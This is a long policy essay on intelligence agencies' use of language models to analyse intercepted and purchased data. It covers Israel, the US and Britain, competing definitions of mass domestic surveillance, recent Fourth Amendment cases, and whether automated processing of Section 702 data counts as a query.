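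Companies have been more forthcoming about classified networks, which are cut off from the public internet. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had built a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on such a network. In June 2025 Anthropic announced models for national security customers, which it said agencies were already using in classified settings. It advertised their skill with intelligence documents and with languages and dialects important to national security. Those skills would help an analyst understand intercepted calls, but also a captured manual or a foreign newspaper. The Pentagon also has contracts with AI companies, but a contract does not by itself show what material the software is used to analyse.

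Named officials have described uses of AI in general terms. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence agency, wrote that their agencies used AI for summarising, generating ideas and finding key information "in a sea of data". *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026), an article by the London-based campaign group Privacy International, cites this as one of several occasions when spy chiefs have advertised their use of AI without revealing exactly what they do with it. The article also points to large American spending on chips and data centres for AI.

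The purpose of one CIA tool is clearer. According to +972 Magazine, it resembles ChatGPT and analyses open-source (publicly available) information. Summarising foreign newspapers doesn't involve reading private communications, but the same tool could summarise private emails just as easily if someone connected it to the Section 702 store. Whether anyone does so depends on the agency's rules and on who has access to which databases, and much of that is secret.

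The public therefore does not know whether the NSA or the CIA uses large language models to analyse the content of intercepted messages, how many messages such models might process, or how often they process Americans' messages. There is also no public American account, like the Israeli one, of software looking for "troublemaking". The lack of one is only weak reassurance, because such a programme would almost certainly be classified. The programmes Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 had run for years before the public learned of them.

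Former American and British security officials told +972 Magazine that Israel takes greater risks than their own countries when it uses AI in intelligence analysis. They may be right, though former officials have some reason to think well of the agencies they worked for. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official now at Oxford, told the magazine that an analyst using such tools might spot threats that people would miss, even before they arise, but might also draw false connections with serious consequences.

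### Britain

Anne Keast-Butler, the director of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made the clearest official statement about AI use in any of the three countries. In a lecture on 27 May 2026, she said GCHQ was embedding "frontier AI", the most advanced models, deeper into its operations to improve algorithms, translate foreign languages and find "needles in haystacks". She also mentioned new partnerships with the laboratories that build such models. The full text is in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up 'hybrid activity' against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026).

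GCHQ's job is to intercept communications, so at least some of the translation probably involves intercepted calls and messages. Keast-Butler did not confirm this, or say whose words the models translate or who the needles are. The threats she mentioned in her lecture were Russian sabotage and assassination attempts, terrorists, cyberattacks and people who sexually abuse children. She said that everything GCHQ does is "legal, responsible and proportionate". Her account is good evidence that the agency uses advanced AI in its work, but it does not indicate whether the agency uses it on protesters.

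Privacy International gave a much broader list in its November 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence Agencies: The Use and Regulation of AI in UK Intelligence Agencies*. The report finds that British agencies are "likely" using AI to summarise, translate, search large collections of data, judge people's sentiments and build profiles. Other Privacy International articles add mapping relationships, predicting people's movements and identifying targets to the list. Sentiment analysis and profiling matter most for dissent, because agencies could use them to sort people by what they think of the government.

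Privacy International calls these uses "likely" because it could not confirm them through freedom-of-information requests, which do not cover the intelligence agencies. In *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* (2026), it inferred some uses from what British police forces do, extrapolated others from intelligence agencies abroad, and relied on assumptions about what AI tools can do. This is a reasonable way to study a secret agency, and Privacy International is candid about it, but it means the British findings are not independent confirmation of what other countries do.

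Privacy International's financial evidence is firmer but less revealing. In July 2025 the government gave a further £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in start-ups with national security uses, which the group says may include AI. In 2021 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would host data for British intelligence agencies. Agencies need computing power and storage to run large models, but they also need both for many other things, so a cloud contract does not show that they are using software to score people's politics. +972 Magazine also reported that British agencies were developing their own language models, without saying which agencies or what for.

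### Finding critics and acting against them

The Israeli evidence shows that a military can train a language model on intercepted speech, in dialects that commercial models handled badly, and give analysts a chatbot that is useful despite its mistakes. Sayedoff's lecture and the New York Times interviews independently support this. The British and American statements make it very likely that those countries' agencies have comparable technology, since they can work with the companies that make the best models.

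The evidence that anyone has used a language model against dissent is much thinner. None of the accounts names a person whom an agency watched or arrested because a model had flagged lawful political speech. The closest is a claim by two anonymous sources that Israel uses its smaller models to search for anger at the occupation or a desire to attack. Such a search could put a man who tells his brother on the phone that he cannot bear another year of checkpoints on the same list as a man who says he is going to stab a soldier. If a commander with a monthly quota then detained the first man, who had only expressed dissent, that would be the abuse critics fear. The sources' account of how commanders choose suspects makes this plausible, but it does not document a case.

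These reports also concern a population under military occupation. In the West Bank, the army that listens to Palestinians' calls also arrests them, can hold them without charge and makes much of the law on which protests are allowed. The NSA and GCHQ cannot arrest anyone. The FBI can, but prosecutors must eventually bring charges in an ordinary court. An American who complained about the government on the phone would therefore have protections that a Palestinian in Hebron does not. Those protections come from law and institutions, not from any limit of the software, which would work at least as well on English because English has far more text to train on than spoken Palestinian Arabic.

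## What counts as surveillance of a country's own people

Much of Americans' legal protection against their own military and intelligence agencies depends on what counts as surveillance. This became a public argument in February 2026, when Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was running on its classified networks, refused to drop a contract term that barred their use for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, answered that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Newswav. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's AI work, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’* that the country already has "a robust set of laws about surveillance" and that no company should add to them. Civil-liberties groups, which mean something different by mass domestic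 surveillance, reply that the government already carries it out.

### Two definitions

Officials have not stated their definition of mass domestic surveillance, but Just Security infers it from what the government excludes. The government does not count data that agencies buy, because the agencies have not compelled anyone to produce it, or foreign intelligence programmes, because these do not target US persons. On this reading, an agency conducts mass domestic surveillance if it deliberately targets large numbers of US persons and obtains their information by intercepting it or by forcing a company to hand it over.

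Critics say an agency conducts mass domestic surveillance if it collects and analyses information that reveals details of the lives of large numbers of US persons, regardless of how it got the information or whom it was targeting.

The officials' definition is easier to enforce, because an inspector can check a court order or a list of targets but would struggle to measure how much of someone's life a database reveals. The critics' definition is closer to what people fear. If an agency learns that someone went to a march, that person is no better off if the agency bought the information than if it collected the information itself.

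| Case | Officials' definition | Critics' definition |
|---|---|---|
| Location records bought from a broker | No: nobody compelled the seller | Yes, if they cover many Americans |
| A citizen's emails, caught because a foreigner was the target | No: the target was foreign | Yes, if the agency analyses many such emails |
| A domestic group with an alleged foreign tie | Depends on whether the tie makes it a foreign intelligence matter | Only if it reaches large numbers of people |
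| Public posts combined into a profile | No: the writer published them | Yes, if the agency profiles many Americans |

### What the Pentagon has bought

Anna, the invented student who emailed a foreign official about a march, might have a weather app that records her phone's location. The app's maker can sell those records to a broker, who can sell them to the government. The government has argued that buying such data is legal, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026).

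The Pentagon acknowledges buying commercial data but has not said how much. Most of what is known comes from reporters and members of Congress, and Just Security collects the main examples. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide, and from other apps with millions of American users. In 2021 the New York Times reported that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency was receiving location data from smartphones, including some in the United States. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. In some cases it includes people's browsing history and the contents of their communications as well as metadata.

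None of these reports shows the military looking up Americans because of their politics. Special Operations Command works mostly abroad, which may be why it wanted the prayer app's data. But the Pentagon still seems interested in data about Americans. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (2026), by Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, cites a New York Times account of the 2026 negotiations. According to that account, the government wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing.

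Michael describes a more limited interest. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that the Pentagon uses commercial data to fine-tune its AI systems and to build better intelligence profiles by learning how people generally behave. He said mass surveillance is "not our business", since the Pentagon is neither the FBI nor the Department of Homeland Security. Even if an agency only wants to study general behaviour, the same records would also let it look up a specific person.

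Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* quotes the most specific official figure, from a letter DIA sent to Congress on 15 January 2021. DIA wrote that its staff had received permission to query the location data of American devices "five times in the past two-and-a-half-years". This suggests staff needed approval and rarely got or sought it. But the figure counts permissions, not people, and one query could cover a single phone or every phone at a demonstration. It is also nearly six years old and covers only one agency.

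### The 2024 framework

In 2024 the intelligence agencies adopted a Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information, which calls for stronger protection of "sensitive" data. According to Just Security, a dataset can qualify as sensitive by containing either a "substantial" volume of Americans' personally identifiable information or more than a "de minimis" (trivial) volume of data on Americans' activities that establish a "pattern of life" over an extended period.

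Each agency decides what these words mean for its own data. Suppose a broker offers four days of location data from 3,000 phones in an American city, without names. One agency could decide that 3,000 is substantial, that the phones are identifiable because they spend each night at someone's home, and that four days is long enough to show a routine. Another could disagree on all three points and buy the file as ordinary data. The framework does not list location tracking as sensitive in itself.

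The framework suggests useful controls, such as restricting access, requiring a written justification and deleting information about US persons. But agencies choose which of these to apply, and it does not address how language models might weaken them.

### From bank records to phone locations

Whether the Constitution requires a warrant for Anna's location records depends partly on the third-party doctrine, a rule that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company. In her majority opinion in the Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan traces the doctrine to two earlier cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators obtained a man's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from his bank. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank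 and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court said the same about the numbers someone dials on a home telephone.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the rule. Without a warrant, police investigating a series of robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search. People carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, so location records reveal far more than a list of dialled numbers. The Court also thought people do not really choose to share these records, since phones create them automatically and it is hard to live without one. It did not decide whether police could get less than seven days of records without a warrant.

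Chatrie began with a robbery at a credit union in Virginia in 2019. Police did not know who the robber was, but he had seemed to be talking on a phone. They got a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to find phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then longer movement records for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The data came from Location History, a service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

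The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little about anyone, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. On 29 June 2026 six of the nine justices held that the police had conducted a search. Kagan, writing for five of them, reasoned that even one trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be private. Police can also choose any two hours from a record of everything, which she called "a virtual panopticon". She gave little weight to Chatrie's choice, because Google had repeatedly urged users to turn Location History on and almost everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something. The Court left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid.

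The decision is directly relevant to political dissent. Kagan gives the example of a protest march, where police could use Location History to find out long afterwards who had been there.

### Why agencies think they can still buy the data

According to Just Security, agencies hold that the warrant requirement applies when the government compels a company to produce records, but not when the company sells them. The facts of both cases support this reading, because police ordered the phone company to hand over Carpenter's records and served a warrant on Google for Chatrie's. Kagan wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy "when they demand the information", and she did not discuss purchases in her opinion. It is also harder to argue that information is private if any business can buy it.

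Other parts of the opinion make the agencies' position harder to defend. Kagan bases the right to privacy on what phone users can reasonably expect, and Anna would expect just as much privacy if an agency bought her records. Kagan sums up the holding by writing that the government conducts a search when it "accesses" location records. She also rejects the idea that people who use their phones normally are sharing information that companies can then freely pass on to the government, as a broker does when it sells location records to an agency.

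It is not clear how the justices would vote in a case about purchased data. Justice Neil Gorsuch, the sixth vote, thought the Court should ask whether the data was Chatrie's property. He relied partly on Google's terms, which called it the user's information and promised to protect it against unauthorised disclosure. He might be more willing to allow the purchase of location data from an app whose terms permit its sale.

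Even if the Court required a warrant for bought location data, brokers could probably still sell agencies many other kinds of data. In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments still fall under the third-party doctrine, although they can reveal as much as location does. Kagan described the warrant requirement as the general rule for officials looking for evidence of a crime. An intelligence agency could argue that its purchases have a different purpose and are reasonable without a warrant.

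The agencies' reading is therefore defensible, but a court could well reject it. Congress could settle the matter by banning such purchases, though the bills to do so have not become law.

### Emails caught because a foreigner was the target

The NSA captured Anna's email to Tomas, the adviser at a foreign ministry, because the agency was targeting him. Officials have good reason not to call this domestic surveillance. An embassy's staff talk to local people all the time, so if every such conversation counted, no government could monitor a foreign embassy without surveilling its own citizens. The term would then cover too much ordinary intelligence work to be useful as a limit.

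Critics are more concerned with how many Americans' messages end up in the archive and what agencies can do with them. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* argues that language models could produce detailed profiles from the Americans' emails and calls that the NSA already holds. The rules on whom the agency may target do not limit how many other people's messages it collects in the process.

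The idea of a target is even less useful for bulk collection under Executive Order 12333, because agencies can collect in bulk without having one. In a programme called SOMALGET, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Almost none of the people it recorded were targets, and they could include an American on holiday who phoned a restaurant. A promise not to target Americans therefore gives them very little protection in a programme like this.

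Anthropic objects to domestic surveillance but seems to accept the officials' view of foreign intelligence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Scott also cites a New Yorker story suggesting that Anthropic was willing to let its tools analyse Section 702 data containing Americans' messages.

### A domestic group with an alleged foreign tie

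Suppose a campaign group in Ohio invites speakers from a European group and sends it a small donation. The US government then designates the European group a terrorist organisation. The Ohio group is a US person, so deliberately spying on it looks like domestic surveillance even by the officials' definition. But the Pentagon's rules allow it to gather foreign intelligence, including on international terrorists, and the Pentagon could claim that the Ohio group is part of a foreign investigation.

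An agency could use foreign intelligence powers against a domestic group with alleged foreign ties. According to Just Security, the Trump administration has designated alleged antifa affiliates in Europe and Palestinian non-profits as terrorist groups, which creates an opening to investigate American organisations with even a weak connection to them. A 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism also encourages investigations of critics' foreign ties. In *Claude and the Constitution*, former government officials who consider Section 702 indispensable urge Congress to ask whether collecting information on "antifa" counts as a foreign intelligence purpose. These sources do not show that the Pentagon has used foreign intelligence powers in this way.

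Foreign governments sometimes fund or direct political groups in other countries, and a rule that no agency may ever look at such ties would help them do it. Much depends on who decides whether a tie is strong enough to justify surveillance. A judge decides for a traditional FISA order, but the executive branch itself decides for most collection under Executive Order 12333.

The critics' definition does not protect the Ohio group either. If the group has 40 members, an agency could read everything they write without conducting *mass* surveillance. A ban on mass surveillance would not stop an agency from watching a few organisers, which may harm a movement as much as watching all its supporters.

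### Public posts and the aggregation argument

Officials find it least objectionable to collect what people have published themselves. Michael complained on a podcast that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk collect public information on people" with its AI system, according to The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*. He told Pirate Wires that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet, and asked why the Pentagon should not do the same. The charge of hypocrisy is reasonable, but the government, unlike an AI company, can put people on a watchlist or arrest them.

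The objection to combining public information is known as the aggregation argument. Amodei's version is that AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and on a massive scale, as Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes him. The argument has three premises:

1. Each item is harmless on its own, and the government can get it without a warrant. Examples are a restaurant review, a photo of a banner or a car passing a street camera.
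2. Together, the items reveal things that none of them reveals alone, such as someone's religion, friends or politics.
3. Some of what they reveal is information the government would otherwise need a warrant to learn.

Critics conclude that if all three are true, the government should face limits on combining the items similar to those on the search that the combination replaces.

Few people would dispute that many such items are harmless on their own, but there is good evidence that combining them reveals more. Language models have predicted people's political party from posts about other subjects and identified the owners of anonymous accounts. The resulting profile can also be wrong, and a false profile may harm someone as much as an accurate one. The Brennan Center warns that AI can mistake satire for a genuine threat.

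The premise about warrants works well for information about people's movements and less well for information about their opinions. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), five justices agreed that tracking a car by GPS was a search, even though anyone could have seen the car on the road, because nobody expected the police to record every journey. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in a court filing that AI could combine millions of public camera feeds to track a whole population. This would require neither a tracking device nor a phone company's records. By contrast, an agent doesn't need a warrant to read a public post in which Anna says what she thinks of arms sales, or to draw conclusions from it.

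The strongest reply is that combining facts the government already has lawfully is just analysis. A detective can read a suspect's letters to the newspaper, follow him for an afternoon and write up the conclusions, and no court would call the write-up a search. Gorsuch asked in Chatrie why an hour or two of digital tracking should invade someone's privacy when an officer following him for the same time would not. A limit on combining facts also has no obvious place. If an agency may combine ten posts but not ten thousand, a judge would need a principle for choosing a number in between.

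The Court avoided this problem in Chatrie by protecting phone location records no matter how short a period they cover. Kagan thought a time limit would be unworkable and asked whether police with a six-hour limit could take one six-hour block and, half an hour later, request another. But protecting each item separately would not work for public posts, because nobody thinks the police should need a warrant to read one, so any limit would have to apply to combining them.

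Critics can answer that the detective was never much of a threat to the public, because he could follow only a few people. The majority in Carpenter made a similar point about tracking suspects, which used to be so difficult and expensive that police rarely did it for long. If AI makes it cheap to profile everyone, that practical limit disappears even though the law has not changed.

I find this answer more convincing as an argument for a new law than as a reading of the Constitution.

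Congress can set a numerical limit or ban a particular use without first finding a principle for when analysis becomes a search, as judges must. Alito argued that legislatures should take the lead on new technology, and Michael also says that Congress and the president should make these rules. Amodei concedes that some AI-driven mass surveillance may be legal now, but only because the law has not caught up with the technology. Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, argues in Verdict that mass surveillance may already violate the Fourth Amendment, so critics disagree about whether the country needs new law.

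### People outside the country

Officials and critics in this dispute have argued mostly about surveillance of Americans. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, objects in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* (2026) that this leaves everyone else exposed. She points out that even Anthropic's restriction covered only domestic surveillance. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* likewise accuses AI companies of treating non-American users as "acceptable collateral".

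American law gives foreigners abroad little protection. Irion writes that the Constitution does not limit the interception of international communications. She also finds little protection in international law, because the United States has accepted no enforceable commitment that would limit AI-driven mass surveillance, and most international agreements exempt national security. Executive Order 14086, which is still in force, forbids surveillance meant to suppress dissent, but she doubts that it offers much protection under the current administration.

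Governments have a serious reason to treat their own people differently from people abroad. A government can arrest, tax and prosecute its citizens, and it can use what it learns about them to stay in power. It has much less control over people abroad, and intelligence agencies exist to learn about foreign threats. This is a good argument for strict rules at home, but not for leaving people abroad unprotected. They cannot vote out the government watching them, and armed forces can detain or kill them.

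A limit on domestic surveillance can leave out many of the people a government monitors. Unit 8200 recorded the calls of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, most of whom are not Israeli citizens, so a rule that protected only Israel's own citizens would not cover them.

If every country protected only its own people, the NSA could still monitor Tomas, and Tomas's government could still monitor Anna. Irion wants binding international rules that require states to respect the privacy of digital communications when they use AI. As a first step, she proposes that the European Union insist on the same safeguards for its citizens' data as Americans have for theirs. That would help Europeans but not Kenyans or Palestinians.

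## Whether a machine reading a message is a search

American law limits what agencies may look for in messages they have already collected, but most of those limits apply only to queries. An analyst must meet three conditions before querying the Section 702 store, and none of them applies to software that prepares messages for searching. Suppose a language model reads and labels every stored email, including the one in which Anna, the invented student, told a foreign official about a march. If this counts only as preparing the data, the agency can label everything it holds without the advance justification that queries require.

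### What the NSA means by processing

Congress defined a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" stored communications or the records about them. It made no exception for preparatory work, but *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* recounts that in 2023 the NSA added one to its own procedures, under which processing is not a query.

Under the definition, software that labels or organises messages is not making a query unless it shows information to a person or "makes affirmative use of information". That phrase would cover a program that put Anna on a watchlist without anyone reading her email.

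ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* gives labelling and indexing as examples of processing and notes that analysts often cannot run a query until software has done this work. If building an index counted as a query, an agency would need a reason to suspect each message before it could search any of them.

### Why the FISA Court approved it

The FISA Court approved the NSA's change in April 2023. The judge reasoned that retrieval is the essence of a query, and that everything from the search terms to the results is a single act. Section 702's rules exist to protect US persons from unreasonable intrusions, and in the court's view an intrusion happens when a US person's information is used or is inspected, whether by a human or an algorithm. The court considered data that software had only made searchable to be inert until somebody retrieved it.

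The court applied this reasoning to a classified NSA system that automatically draws smaller datasets from the main store. It held that the system did not make queries, because analysts still had to run an ordinary query to see anything in the smaller datasets. Those datasets were also less likely than the full store to contain information about US persons.

On the Fourth Amendment, the court weighed the intrusion against the government's interest in foreign intelligence, to which it gives great weight. It considered automated processing much less intrusive than human reading and thought such processing might even protect privacy. That is plausible, since software that recognises an American's email could help an agency restrict or delete it.

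### The CIA's tool

In April 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that mines Section 702 data as it arrives. To use it, an analyst must switch it on when submitting a query, and it returns only information related to that query's terms. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications* quotes the tool's purpose as "to help CIA personnel review large volumes of information efficiently". ODNI (2024) describes the tool as processing information "in a manner that does not involve a query".

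The CIA's procedures, unlike the NSA's, contain no exception for processing. The court approved the tool anyway, because the tool would have met the NSA's definition and retrieves nothing until an analyst runs a proper query. The exception therefore now rests on how the court reads the statute rather than on the NSA's wording, so the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center could presumably rely on it too.

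The government blacked out the technical details of both systems, so the claim in *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* that they probably contain language models is an inference. The court approved the NSA's definition less than five months after ChatGPT came out, so the agency may well have written it with older software in mind, but the wording is broad enough to cover a language model.

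### The observability argument

The court held that a machine's reading intrudes less than a person's, but it did not explain why. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* offers a reason, arguing that an agency invades someone's privacy only when information about that person reaches another human being or has an effect that people can perceive. Neither happens when a machine only sorts messages internally, so on this view the sorting is not a search.

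The premise about privacy has considerable academic support. Orin Kerr, a prominent Fourth Amendment scholar, argues in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) that under the Supreme Court's precedents a search occurs only when information becomes visible to a person. He would judge the whole process, including the search terms, the scan and the output, by what it exposes to people. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, took a similar view of surveillance software in 2005. Everyday experience also fits the premise. A spam filter reads every email its users receive, including love letters and medical results, and hardly anyone feels watched by it.

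The FISA Court's own example shows why the test for an invasion of privacy cannot be only whether a human reads the messages. The judge imagined an algorithm that adds a US person to a no-fly list without anyone reading that person's messages. Under that test, the program would have invaded nobody's privacy. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* therefore counts any effect that people can perceive outside the machine, such as the listing itself. This repairs the argument, but the argument now depends heavily on what qualifies as an effect.

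The claim that sorting has no effect is the weaker premise. In an FBI system holding raw Section 702 data, automatic alerts marked stored items. The Bureau's deletion software could treat any marked item as reviewed by a person and keep it longer than the rules allowed, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). One alert was supposed to mark empty messages but sometimes marked emails with information in their headers. The FBI switched this alert off in October 2024. It cannot tell which markings came from alerts, so it does not know how much data it kept for too long.

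The court thought the intrusion was probably slight because the messages were nearly empty. Still, labels that nobody had looked at could change what the government kept about people, who had no way to notice. Labels can also determine which messages an analyst sees first.

Kerr excludes queries run by AI from his theory because people cannot tell how a model reaches its results. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* replies that only the output matters. This is a fair answer to whether a search has taken place, but it helps less in judging how much the search revealed. When a keyword search returns Anna's email, the analyst learns that it contains the word "march". But if a model returns Anna as a likely organiser, it may have drawn on what she wrote about her health, her church or her friends, and the analyst may never find out which.

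In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a drug dog's sniff does not violate anyone's reasonable expectation of privacy, because the dog alerts only to illegal drugs, which people have no right to carry. A model that labels messages "plans to attend a demonstration" detects something everyone has a right to do, so that reasoning does not apply to it.

### An automatic no-fly listing

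The NSA's definition works well for the no-fly list. Adding a name to the list is an affirmative use of information, so a program that does this no longer counts as processing. The court would treat the automated retrieval that led to the listing as a query, which must meet the same conditions as one an analyst types.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* doubts that current AI could meet them. An agency must give a factual reason for each query before it looks at the data, and the article assumes that a model would have to look first. It therefore concludes that human analysts must start every search. This seems too confident, because a current language model can easily turn an analyst's tip into a plausible written justification without opening the database, though it may not be one that anyone should accept.

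The NSA already automates some searches of Section 702 data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described an agency system that could automatically search the data for identifiers the NSA was tracking under Executive Order 12333. Analysts could run these searches without confirming that each one met the Section 702 standard, although the order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. The government told the court that internal policies compensated for the difference and that suspending the automated searches would significantly degrade the NSA's work. The court was not fully persuaded and asked for more information.

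### A ranked list that nobody has opened

Suppose a model reads every stored message overnight, scores each correspondent on how likely they are to organise protests, and saves a ranked list of names, with Anna in 212th place. No analyst has asked for the list or opened it.

This looks like processing under the NSA's definition, because the model has labelled and organised data, nobody has inspected the result, and saving a list is not obviously an affirmative use of it. The court's decision on the smaller datasets supports the same conclusion.

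The court was reassured, however, that the smaller datasets were less likely to include Americans, whereas a list of protest organisers might include many. A person also wrote the description the model looks for, "organises protests". That description works much like a search term, and the court treats everything from the terms to the results as one act. But nobody has retrieved anything until an analyst opens the list, so it is hard to call the overnight run a query.

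Supporters of the observability argument would say that an unopened list harms nobody. Emily Berman, a law professor whose work they cite, wrote that government action becomes problematic "when it singles out an individual for scrutiny". Her point could equally count against the list, since a ranking singles people out before anyone scrutinises them. The practical danger is that the slow work is already done. The rules on purpose apply when an analyst opens the list, so an official who ignored them, or who had persuaded the agency to change them, would have the names within seconds.

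A recent dispute concerned an FBI tool that showed agents a drop-down list of people who had communicated with a target and how often each person appeared. Agents could select a name to read that person's messages. The Justice Department examined whether they were merely sorting results they already had. In February 2025 it told the court that selecting a name ran a new query, with that person's account as the search term. This reasoning suggests that an analyst who clicked on Anna's name would be running a query about a US person.

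The department's finding was about selecting a name, not displaying the list. Showing an analyst Anna's name and rank would no longer be processing, because a person would be looking at them. But the added rules for US persons might not apply until the analyst clicked on her name, unless the analyst had entered a term that identified her.

The FBI deactivated the tool. The department lacked the historical data to determine whether earlier searches had followed the rules. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), the FBI had not counted these searches, recorded reasons for them or obtained the required approvals, so the reported fall in its searches for Americans in 2024 is based on incomplete data.

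The problem seems to have continued. The Brennan Center, citing the New York Times and the Washington Post, says that the FISA Court issued another opinion in March 2026 about a similar FBI filter, and that the NSA and the CIA were also using such tools. The opinion was still classified in mid-April. If the reports are accurate, the query counts that the three agencies published for 2025 are also too low. None of this required a language model, yet the Justice Department, which learned of the first filter in August 2024, took about six months to settle whether choosing a name from a menu was a search.

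### A question that names nobody

Suppose an analyst types "Who is organising protests against the arms sales?" This is a query, because the analyst is using terms to retrieve messages, so it must meet the usual three conditions. But the question names no American, so the extra protections for US persons do not seem to apply, and the question would not appear in the records of US-person search terms that the statute requires agencies to keep.

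Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center argued on Just Security in July 2026 that because a model matches on meaning, it can find an organiser whose messages never contain the word "protest", without anyone entering that person's name or email address. It can also write and refine its own search terms. The rules restrict access to a particular American's messages, but a model can get round them by going through every American's messages at once.

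This gap predates language models, since an analyst could already search for a topic and get back Americans' emails, but the models make it matter more. A keyword search for "protest" returned many messages that somebody then had to read, whereas a model can return a short list of names with a reason for each. If the model also runs follow-up searches for the analyst, each one would probably be a separate query under the FISA Court's reasoning and need its own justification, but it is unclear whether agencies would treat them that way.

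Patel finds similar weaknesses in the rules that protect Americans after their messages are collected. Agencies can keep messages beyond the usual five years if a senior official determines in writing that they serve a foreign-intelligence need, and a model could draft such justifications faster than officials could check them. An analyst who wants to know which American a report refers to must ask the agency that wrote it, which logs the request. A model that has read several reports might work out the name without asking, so there would be no request to log. The experiments on anonymous interviews and forum accounts make this plausible, though none of them used intelligence reports.

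In *Why Bother “Querying” FISA Databases When You Can “Prompt” Instead?* (2026), Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, imagines an agent asking a chatbot for every communication with more than a 50 percent chance of containing evidence of terrorism, under any definition in American law. The group asks why the agent would not choose 1 percent instead. At that threshold, the list could include messages that the model rated 99 percent likely to be irrelevant.

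The group probably overstates the gap when it says agents would not have to log or justify a prompt like this. The prompt retrieves communications, so it is a query under the statute's definition, and the agencies' procedures require a recorded factual justification for queries. Looking for international terrorists is a proper purpose, but a request to search everything would have trouble meeting the condition that a search be narrow. The group has a stronger case that the prompt would avoid the restrictions that depend on naming an American.

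Restore the Fourth wants the law to count a query each time a model takes in a US person's communication, and to treat each query as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. This would cover ranked lists as well as open questions, which no rule based on search terms can do. It would also be very hard to apply, because software often cannot tell whether a message involves an American until it has read it, so an agency could not know in advance when it needed permission. Read literally, the rule would stop agencies from using language models even to translate stored messages, or to find Americans' emails in order to delete them.

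### The courts' disagreement over queries

Even when an agency plainly makes a query, by searching stored messages for information about an American, courts disagree about whether the Constitution requires anything further. They mostly agree about the earlier collection. Four appellate courts have held that the government may capture Americans' messages while targeting foreigners abroad, although one was ruling on an earlier version of the law.

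In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that such a query is "a Fourth Amendment event" and must be reasonable in its own right. The judges compared the Section 702 store to a phone or computer, which police may seize during an arrest but generally need a separate warrant to search. They were also troubled by the scale, citing an estimate that the government was acquiring almost 250 million emails a year by 2011, far too many for anyone to review as they came in. If officials could search all of that on request, the court wrote, a query would begin to look "more like a general warrant". The court did not decide whether each query needs a warrant, and sent the case back to the trial court.

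In December 2024 the trial court ruled that the government's queries had violated the Fourth Amendment. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026), that decision and the 2019 one support the view that agencies need a warrant, or a recognised exception, to search for an American's communications. The 2024 ruling does not bind other courts, and *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* calls its analysis probably flawed.

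The FISA Court has consistently taken the opposite view. It accepts that a person who examines private communications intrudes substantially on privacy, but it assesses the programme as a whole. In its view, the targeting, minimization and querying rules together make the searches reasonable, so a judge does not have to consider each search. The court approved the procedures again in March 2025. The two outside lawyers it had appointed as advisers agreed that the procedures satisfied the Fourth Amendment under its precedents.

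*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* sides with the FISA Court, mainly because the comparison with a phone is inexact. A phone can hold nearly everything about its owner, while the Section 702 database holds only what an American exchanged with foreign targets. The paper adds that Congress has since addressed one of the Second Circuit's concerns by barring the FBI, with narrow exceptions, from running queries solely to find evidence of a crime.

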